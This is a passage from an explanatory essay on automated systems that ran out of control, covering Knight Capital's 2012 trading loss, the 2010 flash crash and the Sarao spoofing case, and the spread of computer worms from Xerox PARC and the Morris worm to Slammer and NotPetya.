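The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate in the table, the positions would have passed it in about 0.8 seconds. Even if they had grown at only a tenth of that rate at first, they would have passed it in about eight seconds. But the limit was not linked to the program that sent the orders. An enforced limit of $2 million might have been too tight for a firm of Knight's size, since a busy morning could have triggered it without any fault. But at the average rate, even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half, and a 7% loss on that amount would have been $14 million.

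Knight did have such automatic stops elsewhere. Some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when their losses passed a limit. The systems that fed SMARS also checked for mistaken orders, but few controls could catch an error after an order reached SMARS. None compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it, a gap much like the Therac-25's missing check of the beam against the turntable. One rule limited the price of an order to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 parent orders because Knight had received them before the market opened, for the opening auction.

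The remaining option was to disconnect SMARS by hand. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that this normally took a single command, and one called a delay of even a minute or two surprising. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a failing system, and it relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while the program kept trading. According to Bloomberg News, they searched through eight sets of software before finding it. Looking for the cause first is reasonable when delay does little harm, but the staff did not need to understand Power Peg to disconnect SMARS.

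In one attempted repair, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Rolling back is a common response to a bad update, and the old version had run without trouble for years, but only because no orders carried the Power Peg flag. Now customers' orders did, and they started Power Peg on those seven servers too. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback or say how much of the loss followed it. Volume peaked at 9:58, which would be consistent with a rollback shortly before, but that is a guess.

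Accounts differ on who ended the episode. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending the orders. The Wall Street Journal quoted people who said that the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

### The $7.5 million warning

Ten months earlier Knight had suffered a smaller loss of the same general kind. One weekend in October 2011 it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still mistakenly using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

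Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to the checklist for recovery exercises. The SEC criticized Knight for guarding only against a repeat of the same accident and not asking more broadly whether a different system could send mistaken orders for a different reason.

Stale test data and a forgotten order type do not look much alike in advance. But Knight had already reviewed its safeguards because of the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their direct access to exchanges, and that review had the same weakness. Compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. The written description of Knight's systems did not include the desk behind the October loss until July 2012.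 In March 2012, the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the annual certificate without noticing that it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied.

The SEC lists several simple steps that could have prevented the August loss, including a second check of the eight servers, a retest in 2005 and a procedure for reading the e-mails. Each would have addressed one of the failures behind this loss. An automatic limit on the orders leaving SMARS would have worked whatever the cause, so its absence was the more serious failing.

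### What it cost the firm

The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. Knight also asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it buy back fewer shares. The request failed, and the SEC had become stricter about cancelling mistaken trades since the flash crash of 2010, Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted positions at a discount.

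Published figures for the loss vary because they include different things. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, more than its entire revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. Knight put the trading loss at $457.6 million in its third-quarter results, or $461.1 million with professional fees. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, gives a total of $468.1 million by the end of the year, including legal and other costs. Some press reports gave a quarterly loss of $764.3 million, but nearly half of that was an accounting entry for selling new shares below the market price.

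Those new shares kept Knight in business. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) records that Knight's share price had fallen by about three-quarters in two days and that the company acknowledged "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue. On 6 August a group of investors paid $400 million for shares that they could convert into about 73% of the company. Knight said in the same filing that its brokerage businesses had always met their capital requirements. The SEC later found "significant net capital problems", which may refer to strained capital rather than a breach of those requirements.

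Knight avoided bankruptcy but lost its independence within a year. It merged with GETCO, a Chicago trading firm, on 1 July 2013, and Joyce resigned two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). That October the merged company agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

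## Feedback among automated traders in the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. The official investigation did not trace the collapse to a defect in any program, whereas Knight Capital's loss came from one defective program at one firm. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin write in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news that day could explain the fall and recovery.

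The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was written by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It describes automated traders that each had an ordinary purpose but whose reactions to one another's trades produced positive feedback.

### Futures and liquidity

The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The two sides settle E-minis in cash, and one contract that day was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000. An investor who owns many shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because the seller gains when the market falls.

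Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries such as market makers buy from one and sell to the other a little later. High-frequency traders use programs that make many trades within fractions of a second and hold few positions for long. In the E-mini market, neither group was required to keep trading.

A market has liquidity when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. One measure is the depth of the order book, the list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. A sale of 1,000 contracts will hardly affect the price if the waiting buyers want 100,000 in total, but it will use up every buy offer if they want only 1,000.

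### A sell order tied to volume

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. News reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

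This rule is reasonable on most days, because a seller that stays at 9% of the market should not disturb it much, and the program slows down when trading is quiet. Over the previous three days, about 5,900 E-mini contracts had changed hands per minute on average. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours, but on 6 May it finished in 19 minutes.

The rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. That was a poor assumption on 6 May. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, as CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart*. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, describes in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* how the buy side of the E-mini order book shrank. It held about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000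 at 2:40, when the program still had more than 40,000 left to sell.

Market depth close to the current price was stable for most of the day, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even while prices fell quickly. Berman concluded that this gap and trading volume are not always good indicators of liquidity, but the program used only volume to guide its selling.

### How the selling fed itself

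High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, but they did not want to keep them. They soon began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, according to the CFTC and SEC report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The sell program counted all of this as volume. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of lecture slides, describes the same mechanism, which worked roughly like this:

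1. The program sells 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute.
2. High-frequency traders buy many of these contracts, reach the limit of what they are willing to hold, and sell them on, often to one another.
3. Each resale adds to the volume, although no lasting buyer has taken the contracts.
4. In the next minute, 9% of the volume is a larger number, so the program sells more.
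5. Buyers offer lower prices or withdraw, and the cycle begins again with less demand.

An example with invented figures shows how much the program's sales depend on resales. Suppose other traders always exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands a fixed number of times within the minute. The table gives the number of contracts the program sells.

| Minute | Each contract changes hands once | Five times | Twelve times |
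|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

If each contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, the program's own sales hardly affect its speed. If each contract changes hands five times, the program speeds up and then levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With twelve changes of hands, it keeps speeding up, because beyond about eleven (1 divided by 0.09), each contract sold causes the program to sell more than one further contract a minute later.

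Nobody seems to have established whether trading on 6 May crossed that boundary. The 14-second burst suggests it may have done so briefly, though many of those trades probably had nothing to do with the program. The example also leaves out prices, which create a second loop. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share or future once its price falls to a set level. These sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. Some traders also sell because the price is falling.

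### Five seconds without trading

By 2:45:28, buy orders in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, about 1% of the morning's figure. An automatic circuit breaker on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. The circuit breaker is designed for chains of stop-loss orders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that it was triggered if such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then restarted with an auction, as it does every morning.

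The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

The pause interrupted the loop, since no trading means no volume, but it didn't stop the sell program. The program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause, at about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at more than twice that speed, while the price was rising. So the rate of selling alone can't explain the fall, and the shortage of buyers must have mattered at least as much. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return.

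The only evidence that the five-second pause stopped the fall is its timing. The E-mini had lost about 5% in a few minutes without any news, and the low price might have attracted buyers at about the same moment anyway. If the pause did work, it worked before anyone could have found out what had gone wrong. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff searched for the cause while their program went on trading.

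### From futures to shares

The CME's pause applied only to its own futures, and by then arbitrageurs had carried the selling pressure of 6 May into the share market. These traders, who profit from small price differences between related markets, had bought E-minis as they became cheap while selling shares in the S&P 500 companies or in SPY, a fund that follows the index and trades like a share. On a normal day, this is useful because it keeps the prices of futures and shares in line.

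The shortage of buyers was partly due to safeguards. SEC staff interviewed many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares, and Berman reports that they had cut back or stopped trading because they were hitting limits on their positions, risks and losses. They also did not know whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong prices, and weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were right.

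An automatic limit of this kind on Knight's orders would have saved the firm. In the flash crash, such limits protected each firm that had one, but together they removed the buyers the market needed. Firms stopped trading at different times and under different rules, which Berman compared to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits.

Orders from ordinary investors, including many stop-loss orders, then met almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, some at a penny or less. Procter & Gamble, a very large maker of household goods, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, as almost 500,000 shares traded, and then rose more than 25% within five minutes. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have absorbed those sales, but nobody provided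 it.

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear plant because both are complex and tightly coupled. The flash crash fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident much better than Knight's loss does, because a proper test of Knight's software would have found its fault, but a test of the fund company's program would have shown only that it sold 9% of trading volume, as intended.

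### The dispute over the large seller

Chilton thought there was "no one culprit", but others have tried to identify whose behaviour mattered most. Critics of the official report pointed out that the timing of the program's sales did not match all the price moves. Berman accepted this but replied that the order affected the price indirectly, over several minutes, by changing how other traders behaved.

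Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, the program's orders mostly waited for buyers to accept their price, and the program would be much harder to blame for pushing the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), as summarized by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. This weakens Nanex's objection but does not prove that the program caused the crash.

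### What the high-frequency traders did and did not do

High-frequency traders were obvious suspects, and Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked as CFTC staff or contractors, had unusually good data on them. Their records covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and showed the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they selected those that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small relative to their trading. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, around 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They based the classification on behaviour in the three days before the crash, so that panic on the day itself could not affect it.

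The high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed an order for 75,000 contracts, and their trading on earlier days gave no reason to expect them to try.

The paper's main result concerns how traders' holdings changed with prices from one second to the next. Market makers usually bought when the price was falling. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds in which the price rose, and the price usually stayed higher for about 20 seconds after they bought. They seem to have reacted to signals faster than others could change their offers. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not.

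This makes it unlikely that the fast traders' programs malfunctioned or switched to a new strategy, but it does not show that they were harmless. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, as the price fell significantly further. The market makers kept their contracts until after the pause. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They were more careful about causes in the final version, because prices and holdings affect each other.

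Berman came to a similar view of the share market. He rejected the claims that high-frequency traders had forced prices down and that they stabilize prices. Seventeen such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar value traded, about the same share as on other days. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they moved from neutral to selling, in line with the rest of the market, and afterwards they traded considerably less.

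### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home near Heathrow Airport. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes Sarao's method. A program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best selling price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders, so other traders could see them but almost never trade with them. On 6 May it ran for more than four hours in total, changed its orders over 81,000 times and traded only 81 contracts. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the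 order book.

Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In the civil case, he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention after "extraordinary cooperation" with the government in finding other cheats.

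There is strong evidence that Sarao spoofed, but much weaker evidence that he caused the crash. His admission was part of a settlement and covers only a contribution to the imbalance. Aldrich and colleagues, who studied trading at the millisecond level, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions that day combined with a large sell order carried out in an especially disruptive way, which broadly supports the official report. One of them, Joseph Grundfest, is a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

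The timing also raises a problem for the prosecution's account. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. If the orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have eased the pressure. The best reply is probably that they had already discouraged buyers, whose number was falling all afternoon, but the CFTC's published summary contains no measurement of that effect.

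FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao traded the same way on so many days that his trading can't explain the crash on one of them. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he used the program on over 400 trading days. This is a good argument against treating him as the sole cause, but he may still have contributed, because trading that is harmless on 400 ordinary days may do damage when the order book is nearly empty and someone is selling $4.1 billion of futures.

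The 2010 report does not help settle whether Sarao's spoofing contributed to the crash. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but did not look for spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues used data that contain only completed trades, so Sarao's cancelled orders do not appear in them.

If Sarao did contribute, the flash crash is one of the mixed cases, like the Morris worm. He meant to deceive other traders, but according to the CFTC he did so to create price swings that he could profit from, which is very different from intending to collapse the market.

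### August 2015

After the crash, regulators introduced pauses and price bands for individual shares. A sharp fall on 24 August 2015 showed the limits of such pauses. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC staff note, records that the E-mini fell to its limit of 5% below the previous close before the share market opened, and trading in it paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY was already down by more than 5%.

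As in 2010, futures and shares fell together, and an automatic rule halted futures trading. The halt lasted sixty times as long, yet SPY opened 5.2% below its previous close. Chinese shares had dropped steeply overnight, so investors had a reason to pay less, whereas no such news explained the plunge in 2010. A pause can give buyers time to come back if a feedback loop has driven them away, but it won't bring them back if they think the price should be lower.

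## Computer worms and uncontrolled spread

In the flash crash, the feedback ran through prices and trading volume, and the number of trading programs stayed about the same. A computer worm copies itself, so the number of running programs grows. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and send a complete working copy of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Knight Capital's faulty code never ran on more than eight servers, whereas a worm that starts on one computer and doubles sixteen times is running on 65,536, with no further action by the person who released it.

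### The worms at Xerox PARC

The first programs called "worms" were designed to do useful work. Around 1980, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 small computers on a local network, and many of them stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs: Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how researchers there used the idle machines for shared computations. Each worm consisted of several segments, each running on a different machine and storing the number of segments the worm should have. The segments regularly exchanged status messages. If one stopped sending them, another segment found an idle machine and copied the program to it. The researchers left out code for writing to a local disk so that a worm could not damage a colleague's files.

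One night, researchers left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted a computer, it ran briefly, received a copy of the worm and crashed again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, and nobody knew which ones still held a working segment of the worm.

Shoch and Hupp never established why the worm crashed the computers. They suspected that one copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed each new computer before that computer could join the worm. The worm was designed to stop recruiting once it had a full set of working copies, and if they were right, it could never reach that number. The remaining copies kept recruiting until the researchers broadcast a stop command, which they had built in because they vaguely worried that something like this might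 happen. By then about 100 machines had crashed.

Worms at PARC could also grow without any corrupted code. If someone unplugged the link between two halves of the network, a worm with one segment in each half became two worms, because each segment stopped receiving messages from the other and recruited a replacement. When the link came back, there were twice as many segments as intended. Each segment had followed a sensible rule using wrong information. Shoch and Hupp reduced the problem by having segments exchange more information and shut themselves down if they repeatedly failed to receive messages. Later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

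### The Morris worm

In the early evening of 2 November 1988, somebody released a worm on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, companies and government laboratories. Three days later, the New York Times identified its author as Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. The worm ran on two makes of computer, both using Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It got in through a debugging feature that many sites had left switched on, a program that failed to check the length of its input, easily guessed passwords, and lists of computers that a machine trusted without asking for a password.

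Spafford's chronology begins at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. The worm had reached the RAND Corporation by 6:30 p.m., Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley soon after 10 p.m. It arrived at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Within an hour, the infected machine's load, a measure of how many programs are waiting for the processor, rose to 100, compared with a normal night-time load below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

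The worm contained no instructions to delete or alter anything, and all the harm came from overload. Morris's intent is unclear. Spafford noted that the code had no way to stop the spread, and he thought it unlikely that anyone had started it by accident or meant it to stay small. He declined to guess further but considered it possible that the author had intended to clog the network. Morris refused to talk to Cornell's investigating commission. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission could only speculate that he may have had no definite purpose.

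Morris apparently meant the worm to spread widely and quietly, but the overload exposed it. The code is probably the best evidence of that aim. The worm gave itself the name of a common system program, deleted its own files, and replaced itself with a fresh process every few minutes so that no copy seemed to have been running for long. These precautions would make little sense in a program meant to halt computers, since administrators quickly notice a slow machine. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the worm spread much faster than its author expected and that people noticed it for that reason. Morris also contacted a friend at Harvard that night, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm.

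### One copy in seven

Morris had foreseen that the worm might infect the same computer repeatedly, and he wrote a check to prevent it. Each new copy tried to contact any copy already running on the machine. If it succeeded, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. If the check had been reliable, each computer would have ended up with about one copy, however often the worm attacked it.

An administrator could exploit the worm's check for other copies by writing a small program that gave the same reply as a running copy. Every new copy that received the reply might then shut down. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), citing court documents, reports that Morris worried about this. His answer was the one-in-seven rule, under which about one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and never looked for other copies again. Spafford called these copies "immortal".

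Under this rule, the number of copies on a machine grew with the number of infections. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department recorded more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, the rule alone would have left about 32 copies that would never quit.

Even the copies that did run the check often failed to stop. Eichin and Rochlis found several timing faults in it, of the same general kind as the race conditions in the Therac-25:

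- When several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another, they could all look for an existing copy before any was ready to answer. All of them then continued, and most were immune to later checks.
- On a slow or busy machine, the exchange of messages between two copies could run out of time, and again both continued.
- A copy that did agree to quit first finished collecting targets and tried a round of password guesses, so it kept using the processor for a while.

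Extra copies of the worm slowed the computer, which made the check for existing copies fail more often, and each failure left another copy running. A machine with many copies probably also infected others faster, because the copies tended to attack different targets.

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faulty check. The rule would have been enough to overload a machine that the worm infected hundreds of times. The check's timing faults probably mattered more where several copies arrived together or the load was already high. Nobody seems to have run the worm with only one of the two corrected, so there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

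Knight's programmers disabled their program's stopping condition by accident and did not notice for seven years, whereas Morris deliberately weakened his because he feared that other people would use it to block the worm. Neither Knight nor Morris had a separate way to stop the program from outside, though Shoch and Hupp had built one into their worms years earlier.

The usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the Morris worm is poorly supported. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked at MIT, recall that staff there told a television crew that perhaps 10% of the university's 2,000 computers had the worm, which was "a pure guess". Reporters then applied the 10% to the Internet's 60,000 machines, and eWeek was still repeating it in 2001. Spafford cites less than 5%, or under 3,000 machines. According to court documents, cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site.

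### The cure that travelled by e-mail

Administrators soon saw that the worm was arriving through their mail programs, and many shut off mail. This did little to protect them, because the worm had other ways in. Shutting off mail also cut them off from the e-mailed instructions for stopping the worm. Some of these sites relayed mail for others, so a shutdown at one could cut off mail to computers much further away. Eichin and Rochlis write that this held up critical messages for as long as twenty hours.

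Sudduth sent his warning at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, about ten and a half hours after the worm's release. It described three steps that would have prevented further infection, but it got stuck at a major relay that had been shut down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at twenty hours, while *A Tour of the Worm*, another early analysis, gives almost two days. The routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce shows the message reaching the next computer nearly 47 hours later, which supports the longer figure.

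Apart from the shutdowns, people fighting the worm were slow to get information from one another. Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read his own mail that morning because the worm had overloaded the machines, and the warning he sent at 8:18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. A researcher at Berkeley worked out another way the worm spread at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. Purdue installed the published fix for the mail program and found in the afternoon that the worm had returned. People at Berkeley and MIT had known since early that morning that this fix was not enough by itself, but they had not told everyone.

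Complete disconnection kept the worm out, so it was a reasonable choice for administrators who cared only about their own machines, but it left other sites worse off. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, exchanged their analyses of the code, and produced much of the cure. Cutting links to contain a worm is harder to judge when the links also carry the fixes. Most sites were back on the network by 8 November, and within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had founded the first computer emergency response team.

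### "Reckless disregard"

Cornell's commission reported in the spring of 1989 that Morris had written and released the worm alone. It based this finding on his computer files, telephone records and technical reports from other universities. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, the commission rejected the idea that he had done a public service by exposing weak security, because people already knew that Unix had many flaws. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and said it showed "reckless disregard" for them.

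The check for other copies is good evidence for this judgement, because it shows that Morris knew repeated infection could be a problem. He then deliberately let some copies skip the check. He may have thought one in seven was too few to do harm, but he could have tested that on a few isolated machines, and he released the worm on a network that belonged to other people. On this reading he was reckless about the overload but did not intend it.

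The law did not require Morris to have intended the damage his worm caused. Spafford quotes the statute, which made it a felony to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause losses of $1,000 or more. "Intentionally" applies only to the access. A jury found Morris guilty in 1990.

### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, gave a simple mathematical account of how such worms spread. They studied Code Red, which infected web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001. Their model uses the following quantities:

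- N is the number of vulnerable machines on the Internet.
- a is the proportion of them that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1.
- K is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean.

At any moment there are N × a infected machines. Each of them tries addresses at random, and some of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm. Only a proportion (1 − a) are new victims, so each infected machine adds K × (1 − a) per hour. Multiplying the two and dividing by N gives the rate at which the infected proportion grows:

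da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population that mixes freely. Its solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time and T is the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. Early on, a is close to zero and (1 − a) is close to one, so the infected proportion grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Growth is fastest at the halfway point and then slows as infected machines waste more and more of their attempts on each other.

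The model assumes that every infected machine is equally fast, that N does not change, and that infecting a machine twice has no effect. The last assumption would be wrong for the Morris worm, but the model fitted Code Red well. Staniford and colleagues matched it to the hourly number of probes reaching one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and estimated K at 1.8. When the worm became active again on 1 August, after switching itself off in July, K was only about 0.7. The code had not changed, so they inferred that slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers had been patched in the eleven days between, which made each random attempt less likely to find a vulnerable machine.

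An earlier version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July, spread slowly because its copies did not search independently. A mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same sequences of addresses, so each new infection added almost nothing to the search. The number of infected machines grew linearly and never became large. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines that day.

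### Code Red and Slammer

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 5:30 a.m. Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had been available for six months. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They report that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm.

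Code Red and Slammer both tried random addresses, but each of Slammer's attempts took less time. Code Red had to try to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply or a timeout. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply, so its speed depended only on the capacity of the machine's network connection. In the early phase, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average.

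If each worm started on one machine and kept doubling at its initial speed, it would infect 75,000 machines after about 16.2 doublings.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time from 1 machine to 75,000 | 10 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| K, the initial infection rate | 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doubling time calculated from K | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |
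| Time from 1 machine to 75,000, calculated from K | 6.2 hours | 1.6 minutes |

The lower rows differ from the upper ones because the published doubling times do not quite match the equation. Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds is almost exactly 1/K, the time one infected machine needs to find one victim, but the population doubles sooner because each victim starts searching as soon as it is infected. Something similar may explain the Code Red figures, although they come from different measurements. On either calculation, administrators had most of a working day to respond to Code Red before it reached 75,000 machines, while Slammer could reach that many in the time it took someone to read the first alarm.

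Every real worm's growth eventually slows. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine initially infecting 7 others per minute, the logistic equation predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of them in just under two minutes. The measurements followed the equation closely at first, then fell below it because the worm's own traffic had filled many of the network links it needed. Slammer peaked at 55 million infection attempts per second after about three minutes. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average rate per machine, the total would have been about 300 million per second.

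Moore and colleagues note that many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the network but came too late to prevent infections.

Slammer, like the Morris worm, carried no instructions to destroy anything. The damage came from the traffic it generated. Flights were cancelled and cash machines stopped working, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) adds that data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Nobody has claimed authorship, so nobody knows whether the author intended or even foresaw these effects. The author certainly made mistakes in the random number generator, which confined each copy to a limited set of addresses. But the copies started from different points, and there were enough of them to cover the whole Internet together.

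Writers on these worms disagree about whether more varied software would help. Eichin and Rochlis pointed out that most computers on the Internet in 1988 were never in danger because the Morris worm ran on only two makes, and they compared the benefit to genetic diversity in biology. Spafford objected to diversity as a remedy because incompatible systems make it harder for people to share repairs and would not stop a determined attacker. The growth equation supports Eichin and Rochlis on speed. If half as many machines have the flaw, a random search finds them half as often, and the doubling time is twice as long. For a worm as fast as Slammer, however, that is still under twenty seconds, and the extra time would not help an administrator. Moore and colleagues estimated that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in less than an hour.

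### NotPetya

The Morris worm and Slammer may not have been meant to do serious damage, but NotPetya was. On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to install malicious software on its users' computers. Many of these users were firms that needed the program to file their taxes. NotPetya scrambled the data on each machine and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no working way to restore the files. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

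NotPetya's apparent target was Ukraine, which suffered badly, with banks, government offices and transport all affected. But NotPetya also copied itself automatically from each infected computer to others on the same internal network, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix in March. WannaCry had exploited the same flaw in May, until a researcher triggered an off switch in its code. Many international companies had an office in Ukraine whose computers were linked to those at headquarters, and NotPetya spread through these links. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx also lost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The US government roughly estimated total worldwide losses at $10 billion.

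The logistic equation would describe NotPetya poorly. It assumes that any infected machine can reach any vulnerable one, whereas NotPetya moved through company networks rather than searching the Internet at random, and it spread quickly inside each network but hardly at all between them. Although the attack started in Ukrainian accounting software, it was not confined to Ukraine, because multinational companies' internal networks cross borders.

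It is uncertain how much of the foreign damage the attackers wanted. They may have welcomed it as a warning to firms that do business in Ukraine, or they may not have cared. They are unlikely to have planned all of it, because the Russian oil company Rosneft was among the firms that reported an attack that day. NotPetya was plainly an attack, but once it was running, the attackers seem to have had no more control over where it spread than Morris had over his worm in 1988.

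## Boeing's MCAS and automation that overrode its operators

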